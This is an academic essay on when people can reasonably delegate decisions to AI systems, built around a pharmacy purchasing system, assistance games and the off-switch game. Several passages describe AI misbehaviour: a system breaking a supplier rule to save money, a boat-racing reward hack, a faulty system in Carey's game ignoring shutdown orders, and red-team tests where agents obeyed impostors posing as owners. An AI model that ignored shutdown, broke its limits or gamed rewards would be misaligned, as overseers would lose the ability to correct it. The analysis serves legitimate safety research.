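A less obvious failure involves three states, to which the principal assigns probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A bet pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so she expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. The agent may hold any of three sets of beliefs, all of which favour the bet, so it will certainly take the bet if she delegates. Yet she trusts this agent on every yes-or-no question, in the sense that whenever it is at least t confident of something, so is she. Similarly, a manager might be right to trust a system's probability for every single event but wrong to let it place orders,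 because orders depend on how much is at stake as well as on what is likely.

It may be easier to judge a system's accuracy than to judge directly whether it deserves trust. Dorst and colleagues show that a principal totally trusts an agent's estimates exactly when she expects them to be more accurate than her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. One measure is not enough, and they give an example in which the principal expects the agent to beat her on the Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, for every proposition she considers, but still does not trust it. So a vendor who advertises one good score has not shown that a pharmacy should let the system decide everything.

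### When the system has different values

Total trust is enough only if the agent has the principal's values. Herrmann and colleagues drop this assumption and suppose that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, while the principal is uncertain about them. They prove that she should be willing to delegate every decision in a rich enough range only if the agent prefers whichever of two acts she would expect to be better once she learned its beliefs and values. This rules out almost any disagreement about what is worth doing, since a rich enough range will include a decision where the disagreement leads them to prefer different acts.

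The demand falls sharply if she delegates only some decisions. Suppose the manager treats a contaminated batch as a loss of £1,000, while the system's goal treats it as a loss of £800. The uncertified supplier adds 0.049 to the risk of contamination, so the manager would pay up to £49 more for the certified drug and the system would pay up to £39.20 more. Their choices differ only when the price difference is between those two figures. If the pharmacy stocks only drugs with a price difference below £30 or above £60, the misaligned system will place every order as she would have wanted. She still could not reasonably leave all purchasing to it, because some other drug might have a difference of £45.

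Limited delegation can also make sense when the principal and the agent have different beliefs. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, a principal is 50% confident of rain and will be able to place a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The agent will be either 60% or 40% confident of rain, but the principal thinks it is far too cautious. If she learns that the agent is 60% confident, she will be certain of rain, and if she learns that it is 40% confident, she will be certain of a dry day. We can compare three arrangements by what she expects to gain.

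| Price of the bet | She decides alone | The agent decides | She hears the agent's estimate, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

At any price, she does at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding alone, and at middling prices she does better. But at a price of 0.9, the agent will refuse a bet that she would have accepted if she had heard its estimate. Delegating this kind of bet is reasonable even though she would disagree with some of the agent's choices.

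The essay *local trust*, a companion to Dorst and colleagues' paper, makes the same point with a weather forecaster, Alice. You start out 40% confident of rain. If you learn that Alice is at least 75% confident, you become 75% confident, but if you learn that she is exactly 75% confident, you go only to 70%, because she tends to be overconfident at that level. Whatever the odds, you should still prefer letting her bet for you to betting without her forecast, though hearing the forecast and correcting it would be even better.

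For a manager, the third arrangement means having the system report its estimates and choosing the supplier herself. If she rejected this arrangement, she would have to justify that decision by the time it would take her to choose. That is a good defence when there are five hundred routine orders a day, but a poor one for a single order of a dangerous drug.

Herrmann and colleagues add a complication they call reach, which is that an agent may face different decisions from the ones the principal would have faced. A purchasing system might deal with hundreds of suppliers the manager would never have contacted, some better than her usual ones and some much worse. In an extreme case, she should delegate even to an agent that is trying to harm her, if the worst thing it can do is better than the best thing she can do. Conversely, a system with her exact values might be a bad choice if it is likely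 to get into situations she would have avoided. She therefore has to consider both which suppliers the system can reach and how well it chooses among them.

### Limits on discretion

A principal can usually choose how much to delegate. Economists since Bengt Holmström have studied how much discretion to allow, often assuming that the principal cannot change the agent's goals but can forbid some of its actions.

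A small calculation shows how such a limit works. Suppose demand for a drug next week is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 boxes. The system can predict the demand exactly, and the manager cannot. But the system always orders 10 boxes more than the demand, because its designers treated empty shelves as worse than waste. The manager's loss is the square of the difference between the order and the demand.

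| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The manager orders 50 boxes every week | 833 |
| The system orders whatever it likes | 100 |
| The system may order at most 90 boxes | 87 |

The limit has no effect when demand is below 80. Above that, the system orders 90 boxes, which is right on average for demand between 80 and 100. The manager loses a little of the system's information about demand at the top of the range but removes its bias there.

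The best maximum is 100 boxes minus the system's bias, so the more the system over-orders, the lower the maximum should be. At a bias of 50, the maximum is 50 boxes. The system then orders 50 every week, which is what the manager would have done without it, so it is useless to her.

Limits matter for responsibility because delegating without them can be unreasonable even when the decision to delegate is sound. A manager may have had good reason to use the purchasing system and still be at fault for leaving out a certified-only rule that would have taken her a minute to add. The fact that the system performed better than she would have by hand does not excuse her, since she could have kept most of its benefits with less risk. But she can only impose limits she has thought of, and no instruction covers everything.

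### Formal and real authority

It is not always clear who has delegated what. Aghion and Tirole's 1997 article *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A boss who signs whatever her better-informed deputy puts in front of her has formal authority, while the deputy has real authority.

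The manager who approved orders without seeing the supplier was in the boss's position. On paper she had delegated nothing, because every purchase needed her approval, but the system chose the suppliers. The release button gave her formal authority, but she had little real authority because of how the screen was designed.

Real authority can also pass to a system without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a manager checks every order the system proposes for a month, finds no mistakes, checks one in ten the next month, and eventually approves them all unread. She never decided to delegate, but we should still judge what she did as a delegation, by asking whether the orders she had checked justified leaving the rest to the system. If they did, she may have acted reasonably, even if the company's records show that she personally approved a bad order.

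Herrmann and colleagues summarise Aghion and Tirole as finding that delegation becomes attractive when the agent is well informed and shares the principal's aims. They object that models of this kind assume the principal knows how far the agent's aims differ from hers. If the manager's system over-orders by 10 boxes, she has to estimate that figure from its past orders. Orders from ordinary weeks alone give her little evidence of what the system will do in a shortage.

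### When a reasonable delegation ends badly

Suppose the manager has done all of this well. If she ordered by hand, she would choose the uncertified supplier by mistake once in every hundred orders. Long trials have shown that the system does so once in a thousand, and she has instructed it to buy only from certified suppliers, which it nearly always does. Then it breaks this rule to save money, the batch is contaminated, and patients fall ill.

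She is counterfactually responsible if she could have ordered carefully enough to be sure of avoiding the supplier. But no practical alternative would have made the harm less likely, so her degree of blameworthiness is 0. The people who built and tested the system may have been just as careful. Is anything missing if nobody is to blame?

Calderonio lists the philosophers Tigard and Königs among those who deny that learned systems create a responsibility gap. One argument for their position is that the harm in such cases is ordinary bad luck. Every way of buying drugs carries some risk, and people have done all that anyone could ask if they keep that risk as low as they reasonably can. When the certified supplier ships one of its rare bad batches, the families have suffered a misfortune, and nobody thinks a culprit is missing. Matthias himself accepted that society should absorb the loss when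 the remotely steered Mars vehicle fell into a hole through nobody's fault. On this view, it makes no difference whether the unlucky event took place inside a learned system or in a supplier's factory.

The opposing argument relies on Himmelreich's substitution, which puts a human in the system's place. If a human buyer had ignored the manager's rule to save money, the families could have blamed him, even if the manager had been reasonable to hire him. When the system makes the same purchase, they have nobody to blame. The certified supplier's bad batch is different, because a human buyer would not have been to blame for that either. So there is a responsibility gap when the system does something a person would have been at fault for doing, but only bad luck when a careful person might have done the same.

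A defender of the bad-luck view can reply that this comparison proves too much. A person who threw a branch at a passer-by would be to blame for the injury, but nobody says there is a responsibility gap when a storm brings down a branch. The best answer is probably that the storm has not taken over anyone's job. The pharmacy's system has no duties to anyone, but it now makes the choices once made by a buyer who owed the patients some care in choosing suppliers and could answer for his decisions.

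I find this answer convincing as far as it goes, but it does not show that anyone was wrong to replace the buyer.

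## What the system must know about the principal's intent

The instruction "keep the drug in stock at the lowest cost" leaves open whether the pharmacy manager would accept uncertified supply. If she would, the system did what she wanted, and it is easy to hold her responsible for the purchase. If she would not, she can tell the patients' families that the system misunderstood her. So we need to ask what information the system had about her intent and how it could have obtained more.

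### Why no instruction is complete

A longer instruction from the principal would still have had gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the problem to one that economists and lawyers have studied for decades. A complete contingent contract specifies what the agent will receive for every action in every situation, and hardly anyone can write one. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the buyer does not mean to pay for rotten peas, and nobody expects a delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

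People leave gaps in contracts partly because they cannot foresee every situation, and thinking through the ones they can foresee takes time. Some conditions are also hard to describe or check, such as whether a supplier is "reputable". Other gaps are deliberate, because the parties expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then or let a court decide. Adding a term can also make a contract worse. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the tests do not measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, price is the easiest thing for the pharmacy manager to measure, but an instruction that mentions only price tends to make the system neglect everything else she cares about.

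Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same gaps appear in a reward function, the numerical score that designers train a system to maximise. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race.

Human agents can work under incomplete contracts because they fill the gaps with knowledge from outside the contract. If a vase appears in the path of a worker hired to carry boxes across a room, she will walk around it even though her contract does not mention vases. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers would call her unwritten duty to avoid the vase an implied term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A rule against breaking things would not solve the problem, because the boxes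 might contain equipment that doctors urgently need, and delivering them quickly would then matter more than the vase.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can consult laws and customs as a worker does. A human buyer at the pharmacy would probably know that people expect care in buying medicines. But custom will not settle everything. Careful managers may differ on whether to use a particular supplier, so the system still has to find out what this manager wants.

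### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a system that serves someone whose goal it does not know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defined it for two players, a human and a robot. Earlier methods inferred a person's goal by watching her and assuming that she acted efficiently. A robot that used them to learn from someone fetching coffee could wrongly adopt the goal of having coffee itself. These methods also left no room for teaching, because the quickest way to make coffee is seldom the best way to show someone how.

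In the game, the human's goal is a parameter θ, which is drawn at random from a probability distribution that the human and the robot both know. Only the human sees the value of θ. At each step, both players observe the state of the world and choose their actions, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the actions and θ. The solution is the pair of strategies with the highest expected total reward. The robot has no competing goal, so the human gains by teaching it and it gains by learning.

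The paper's example concerns paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two paperclips. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.04 in value on her own items, but the robot can tell that she is nearly indifferent. It then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her in total.

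Real goals are far more complicated. Early studies used about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) used an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

### The off-switch game

The simplest assistance game for our purposes has a single proposed action. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses it to study when a robot would leave its own off switch working, but it also serves as a model of asking permission. The action is worth U to the human. She knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

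- It can act at once, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then allows it if U is at least 0, and otherwise switches the robot off.

If the robot waits, the result is worth whichever is larger, U or 0. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same holds on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. The gain is the smaller of E[max(U, 0)], the expected benefit the robot would miss by never acting, and E[max(−U, 0)], the expected harm it would do by always acting.

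*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant can book Alice an expensive hotel, and it estimates that the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant proposes the hotel first, there is a 60% chance she accepts, and the average value is then 30, so proposing is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and proposing 40.5. Asking still helps, but only slightly, because the chance that she accepts is already 90%.

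The argument holds only if Alice's decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other options. Suppose that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, however much is at stake. For the first hotel, proposing is then worth 18 − 26e, which is better than booking as long as she errs less than about 31% of the time. For the second, proposing is worth 40.5 − 41e, so booking without asking becomes the better choice at an error rate of just over 1%. Neth points out that Alice's answer can also mislead if the assistant mishears it.

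Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who is more likely to err when little is at stake. They also find that the robot does better to wait for the person's decision when it is uncertain and the person is reliable. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about its task and the toddler is a poor judge of how well the car is doing it.

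### When the system should ask

We can now work out whether the purchasing system should ask the manager about uncertified supply. Let p be the system's estimate of the probability that she finds it acceptable. Buying the uncertified drug is worth 10 to her if she does and −30 otherwise. Buying the certified drug is worth 0, and answering a question takes time and attention worth 1 to her.

- Buying uncertified without asking is worth 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30.
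- Buying certified without asking is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 10p − 1, because the system buys uncertified if she says yes and certified if she says no.

Asking is better than the certified purchase when 10p − 1 > 0, which means p is above 0.1. It is better than the uncertified purchase when 10p − 1 > 40p − 30, which means p is below 29/30, or about 0.967.

| p | Buy uncertified | Buy certified | Ask |
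|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −28 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −10 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.98 | 9.2 | 0 | 8.8 |

This is the off-switch game with a loss from waiting. Without that loss, asking would be worth the smaller of 10p and 30(1 − p), where p is the probability that the principal would accept the uncertified drug. The system should ask whenever this value is greater than the loss from waiting. The range of p where asking is better extends closer to 100% than to 0%, because an unwanted uncertified purchase is three times as bad as a missed saving. At 90%, a system that followed its best guess would buy the uncertified drug, but asking is still better.

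The range also depends on how many orders one answer covers. If the manager's answer applies to a hundred similar orders, the cost per order falls to 0.01, and asking is best for any p between 0.001 and about 0.9997. A system that places five hundred orders a day should therefore ask for rules more readily than for decisions on single orders. If the manager gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the range for a single order narrows to p between about 0.33 and 0.93.

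The system's uncertainty should match its evidence, because an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the off switch. If a designer made the system less sure of itself so that it always asked, and the correct p were 0.99, the manager would lose 0.7 per order, because buying is worth 9.6 and asking 8.9.

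Researchers have begun to build this rule into assistants based on large language models. *Value of Information* (2026) describes an assistant that weighs each question's expected benefit against the burden of asking it, asks the question with the highest net benefit, and acts once no question is worth asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a language model to propose several possible intents, simulate the user's answer under each, and estimate how much the answer would improve the result. More commonly, assistants keep asking until they are confident enough about the user's intent, which can waste questions on details that don't affect the task.

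In a test on household tasks, the researchers' method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask for clarification, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when allowed to reason for longer. The "users" were language models, so we do not know how well the method would predict what a busy manager would say.

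### Five assumptions

The calculation relies on five assumptions about the manager and the system. Her responsibility for the purchase can be based on what she wanted only if all five hold.

First, her true intent must be among the possibilities the system considers. The pharmacy calculation allowed for only two, that uncertified supply is acceptable or that it is not. She might accept it for skin creams but not for injections, or only after a laboratory test, and a yes-or-no question gives her no way to say so. Learning from evidence shifts probability among possibilities, but if the system gives one a probability of zero, no answer can raise it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cannot list every intent a person could put into words, so their assistant works with a small set and revises it as the conversation continues.

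The system must also have the right human model, meaning the right assumption about how the manager's words and actions depend on her intent. The value of p comes from this model. Suppose the system initially assigns equal probability to her accepting and not accepting uncertified supply, and her instruction doesn't mention certification. How strongly her silence suggests that she would accept it depends on how often a manager who objected would have said so.

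| Chance that a manager who objects would say so | p after her silence | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | Asks |
| 95% | 0.95 | Asks |
| 98% | 0.98 | Buys uncertified |

Contracts are incomplete because people leave out many things they care about, which is a reason to doubt the figure of 98%. The starting probability also has to be right. Assistance games usually assume that both players know this probability, so the human can work out what the robot will infer from her behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes this assumption explicit. In practice, the manager has probably never considered what the system would infer from her silence.

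Asking the manager a question helps only if she knows her intent, keeps to it and answers truthfully. Knowing it can be hard, because whether uncertified supply is acceptable depends on facts that the system may have and she may not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies such cases. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. New code on the old version crashes the computer, for a payoff of −5, while old code on the new version fails harmlessly, for a payoff of −1.

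If the assistant always waits for her decision, her best policy is to approve on the new version and refuse on the old one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking, since it can do little harm, and waits only when it has the new code. If the assistant can tell her which code it has, she can decide correctly every time, and the average rises to 2. The purchasing system should therefore tell her about the 5% contamination rate when it asks for her decision.

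The original assistance game fixes θ, the principal's intent, at the start. If she changes her mind after answering, the system will act on an intent she no longer has. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's private goal differ from round to round, so an old answer may not hold for a new order. Neth adds that a proposal might change what she wants.

Truthfulness comes easily in a game with one human, because she and the system want the same thing, but it is less certain with several humans. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that serves several people with different goals, and shows that each may have an incentive to mislead it. For example, two branch managers competing for the same stock might both exaggerate how urgently they need it. Even a single manager may not be candid if the pharmacy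 keeps a record of her answers. She might want the savings but not want a record of her approving uncertified medicine, and so tell the system to use its judgement.

So far we have assumed that the system pursues the manager's intent and not a measurable proxy such as money saved. Suppose instead that its designers trained it to maximise savings, and that buying the uncertified drug is worth 10 to it whether or not she approves. Asking first is worth at most 9, so the system will never ask, however unsure it is of her wishes. Uncertainty about her intent makes a system ask only if it is trying to satisfy that intent. Neth argues that even then it may not ask, because some reasonable decision rules, such as those that give extra weight to the worst case, can lead a system to turn down free information.

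Finally, the system must be able to ask the manager before the act becomes irreversible. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, recommend stricter controls for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, than for tasks like drafting an email. If the manager can undo a purchase, the system has less reason to ask first. Suppose that she reads every order confirmation at no cost and can cancel an unwanted order for a fee of 2. Buying first is then worth 10p − 2(1 − p), and asking is better only for p between 0.1 and 0.5. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant also often skipped the question when users could easily correct its answers. But buying first works only if the manager reads the confirmations and cancels bad orders before patients take the drug, and the experiments on reviewers described earlier suggest that she would miss some of those orders.

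Asking before every act doesn't solve the problem either. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the off-switch result, describes a hypothetical household robot that checks with its owner before picking up each mug. The robot would never do anything she objected to, but she would get very little use out of it.

### Whether the act is the principal's own choice

Suppose all five assumptions hold. The system reports to the manager that the cheaper supplier is uncertified and has a contamination rate of 5%, and prompts her to decide whether to buy from it. She says yes. We can then treat the purchase as her own choice, carried out by the system. She could have secured either kind of purchase and knew how, so she passes the tests of both power and knowledge. Her choice also raised the risk of contamination by the full 0.049, so the system bears no remaining responsibility. Her responsibility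 would have been the same if she had picked the supplier from a catalogue herself.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) proposes the broader principle that a principal is answerable for what a system does as long as she has given it authority to act for her and can withdraw that authority. A later section covers the rules about authority in the law of agency. As a claim about moral responsibility, the principle seems too broad. A manager could authorize a system to buy drugs and be able to withdraw that authority at any time, even though the system misread every instruction she gave. She would be answerable for putting it in charge, but the purchases would not be her choices.

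The case is harder when the assumptions hold but the system does not ask. If p is 0.98, buying the uncertified drug without asking is best by the manager's own values, but one in fifty managers about whom the system had the same evidence would have objected. Suppose our manager is one of them. The system made no mistake, but it bought something she did not want. We cannot say that she chose the purchase, at most that she would have accepted the risk to avoid being interrupted.

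Hypothetical acceptance is a weaker basis for responsibility than an actual choice. If a clerk makes a reasonable guess about what to buy instead of asking his manager, she may well say that she would have wanted him to guess, but she can still deny having approved the purchase. If she set the penalty for asking a question herself, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' design allows, she would have chosen how often to be interrupted, knowing that fewer questions mean more wrong guesses. We could then hold her responsible for that policy even if she never saw the order.

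None of the five assumptions guarantees that the system is good at its job. It might know exactly what she wants and still accept a forged certificate as genuine. Whether she should have relied on it then depends on how well it judges suppliers, the subject of the previous section.

### When the intent is wrong

The manager may want something she should not want. Suppose she knows that 5% of the cheaper supplier's batches are contaminated, does not care, and tells the system to buy from it. All five assumptions can still hold. The purchase is her own choice, and since her intent was bad, she is to blame for it. It also becomes harder for her to blame the system the better it understood her.

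Under Himmelreich's substitution test, some responsibility is still missing even though the manager is fully responsible, because a human buyer who knew the contamination rate would have shared the blame. The loss of a person who might have refused to place the order matters more to the patients.

Tomašev and colleagues discuss a related danger, the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate follows without critical thought. They want systems to notice when a request breaks no explicit rule but is doubtful enough to challenge or refer to a human. If the manager has to confirm her order after such a challenge, it becomes even clearer that the choice was hers.

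She might instead approve the uncertified supplier because she mistakenly believes its drugs are as safe as any other's. If the system has the contamination figures and leaves them out of the question it asks her, it carries out her stated choice, but she has the excuse of ignorance. We should then ask whether she could reasonably have found out, and who designed the question. The assumption that she knows her intent must therefore include knowing the facts her intent depends on. If it covered only her preferences, a system could satisfy all five assumptions and still leave her unaware of what she had agreed to.

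### Harm to third parties

The patients bear the risk of contamination, but the figures of 10 and −30 measure only what the purchase is worth to the manager. Suppose she finds the uncertified drug acceptable, so buying it is worth 10, and a contaminated batch does 1,000 worth of harm to patients on the same scale. The uncertified supplier adds 0.049 to the probability of contamination, which raises the expected harm by 49. A system with perfect information about her intent will buy the drug, leaving the manager and patients worse off by 39 in total.

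Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, and socially aligned if its goals take account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. He learns that it is making users more politically polarised but does nothing. The system achieved what he wanted at the expense of other people, so it was directly but not socially aligned.

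Mark is clearly responsible for continuing to run it. So is a manager who knows about the risk to patients. The purchase counts as her own act because she approved it, but it is still impermissible, since she cannot consent to the risk on the patients' behalf. A manager who had no reason to foresee the harm has an excuse, just as she would if she had bought the drug herself.

Having the system weigh the patients' interests against the manager's may prevent a good deal of harm, but it also makes the system's decisions harder to trace to anyone's intent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count people affected by a system among those whose values it should reflect. Suppose the manager wants the uncertified drug, but the system buys the certified one on the patients' behalf. The drug arrives late, and a patient suffers for lack of it. Neither the manager nor the patients chose this outcome, which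 resulted from the system's own view of what was best overall.

A fixed limit avoids this drawback. If the law forbids uncertified purchases, legislators have made that part of the decision and can answer for it, and the manager is responsible for what she chooses within the limit. Korinek and Balwit likewise expect social alignment to depend on laws and norms from outside. But legislators, like managers, cannot foresee every case, so their rules will also be incomplete.

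## What happens when the system is wrong about the intent

Suppose that p, the purchasing system's estimate of the probability that the manager accepts uncertified supply, is 0.98. That is above the ask-or-act rule's upper limit of about 0.967, so the system buys the uncertified drug without asking. But the estimate is wrong, and in cases like this one managers accept the uncertified drug only 70% of the time. The true averages are then:

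- Buying uncertified without asking is worth 10 × 0.7 − 30 × 0.3 = −2.
- Buying certified is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 10 × 0.7 − 1 = 6.

The system estimates that it gains 0.4 per order by not asking, but it actually loses 8. It would do better never to use the uncertified supplier.

The error can last a long time, because a system that does not ask gets no answers to correct it. Suppose managers do report every purchase they object to. If the system's 98% estimate of acceptance comes from 49 acceptances in 50 earlier cases, one complaint lowers it to 49/51, or 96.1%, and the system starts asking. If the estimate comes from 4,900 acceptances in 5,000 cases, the system will place about 250 more orders, 75 of them unwanted, before it asks.

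Someone outside the system could find the error much sooner by picking ten of these purchases at random, each from a different pharmacy, and asking the managers whether they object. The chance that two or more object is under 2% if the estimate is right, but 85% if the true acceptance rate is 70%.

### Intents the system rules out

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a small game in which the system assigns zero probability to the truth, so no evidence can correct it. The system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human recommends an action, and the system decides whether to follow the recommendation. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the system values the risky action at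 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

A system with the sign error always takes the risky action, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In the 5% of games where it has the error and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in the other games, so on average she loses by playing, whatever she recommends.

Carey then lets her order a shutdown, worth 0, after the system has started down the risky path. The faulty system ignores the order. The order is evidence about θ, since she would want to stop if θ were 1, but the system values carrying on at 2 or 54, depending on θ, and stopping at 0, so no belief about θ would make it stop. The off-switch result does not apply because it requires the system's beliefs about the human's goal to be correct given the evidence. Carey's system allows for being wrong about θ but not about the formula that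 contains it.

Engineers could instead hard-code the shutdown so that the order works whatever the system calculates. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. Her payoff is 1 with a sound system and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. This approach fails if the faulty system can reach its goal by a route on which the switch does not work. Rewarding the system for shutting down does not reliably help either. If the reward is large, a sound system shuts down too. If it only matches what the system would have received by continuing, the result depends on whether avoiding the switch slightly lowers or raises the system's total reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later gave a proof that no single reward score can meet all five standard criteria for a system that accepts correction. It proposes several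 scores in a fixed order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

A trial period may not reveal the error. In one proposal that Carey examines, the system follows the human's recommendations for a while and acts alone only if it has predicted them well. Suppose the pharmacy's system records both suppliers' versions of a drug under one product code. The manager buys the certified version every day, and the system correctly predicts that she will order that code. When the trial ends, it orders the same code from the uncertified supplier.

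### Telling goals from mistakes

A system needs a human model to work out the manager's intent from what she does. It cannot learn this model just by watching her, however long it watches, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

If a system already knows what a person would do in every situation, it can try to split this behaviour into a goal and a "planner", which turns the goal into actions and contains all her biases. But any goal fits the behaviour, because we can pair each goal with a planner that produces the same actions.

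Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the goal reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd explanations are barely more complex than that, such as that the person wants nothing and acts from habit. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart in which the goal is reversed and the planner always pursues the opposite of its goal. The counterpart is about as simple because writing it takes only two added minus signs.

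Suppose the manager always buys the certified drug. She may want safe medicine and be good at buying it. She may be indifferent and buy it from habit. Or she may want contaminated medicine and be reliably bad at getting it. All three explanations predict the same orders, so a longer purchase history would not distinguish them.

Asking the manager what she wants does not avoid the problem, because her answer is more behaviour for the system to interpret. If she says she does not want uncertified medicine, the system can learn her intent only by assuming that people usually say what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. People share many normative assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody has made a mistake. A developer can build some of them into a system, so the theorem leaves room for systems to learn intent. But somebody has to choose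 the assumptions, and observing the manager will not by itself show that they chose badly.

### A human model that is nearly right

Small errors in the developer's assumptions can often cause large errors in the inferred goal, as Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Inverse reinforcement learning refers to methods that infer a goal from behaviour. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two goals by how differently they rank all possible ways of acting, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite one. They prove that any error in the assumed discount rate, which is how much less a person values something for having to wait, can put the inferred goal at least 0.5 from the true one, a distance they regard as very large.

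In an invented example, a supplier called North asks for a deposit of £100,000 and pays back £105,000 a year later. The manager discounts the future at 4% a year, so the repayment is worth £100,962 to her now and the deposit gains her £962. She picks North over an otherwise identical supplier. The system assumes that she discounts at 6%, at which the deposit would lose her £943. It therefore infers that she values something else about North at £943 or more, and it pays extra for North's drugs even when there is no deposit. If the deposit and repayment were ten times as large, this mistaken estimate would be too.

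The proof uses the same idea. We can add payments to a person's goal that cancel out exactly at one discount rate, so they don't affect what she does. At any other rate they leave a remainder, and since the payments can be as large as we like, that remainder can outweigh everything else she wants, however close the two rates are. The same happens if the system is slightly wrong about how actions lead to results.

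Skalse and Abate also show that under any continuous human model, which includes the usual models of noisy choice, a tiny change in a person's behaviour can reverse the inferred goal. Such a reversal often does little harm. A manager who slightly prefers North acts almost exactly like one who slightly prefers South, so they are easy to confuse, but neither loses much from the mistake. The distance measure does not reflect this because it ignores how strongly a person holds her preferences.

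Some errors are harmless by this measure. A system that is wrong only about how often the manager makes random slips still gets the ranking right. The negative results also describe the worst case, which a developer might avoid if she could rule out strange goals without ruling out the true one. But Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), states that the standard human models are well known to be wrong in most applications, so a developer who uses one cannot claim to be surprised by the error.

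### Answers that mislead

Even a system with a good model of the human can go wrong if it relies on an outdated answer. Suppose the manager accepts uncertified supply today, but each day she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing her mind without telling the system. After 34 days, the probability that she still accepts it has fallen below 0.967. The system should then ask again, even if only one order depends on the answer.

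The answer may also come from someone else. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make agents fail. The agents were based on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and had access to email, chat and files. Some obeyed people who were not their owners, and the researchers found ways to pose as an owner. If a sales representative could approve a purchase in the manager's name, the approval would not be evidence of the manager's intent. The researchers were looking for any failures they could find, so their cases do not show how common such failures are.

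A badly written question can produce a misleading answer from the right person. *LHAW* (2026) reports on agents that could question a simulated user about long tasks with missing information. In trials where the agent asked at least one question, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, asked too much 38% of the time, and Google's Gemini models asked too little 31% of the time. The most common fault was combining several questions into one. If the purchasing system asks, "May I use the cheaper supplier and have the order delivered tomorrow?", a manager who says yes may have been thinking only about delivery.

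Developers can train models to ask better questions. The model in *Asking What Matters* (2026) learned to ask for information that affected a programming task and that the user could provide. It matched the performance of GPT-5, now an old model, while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

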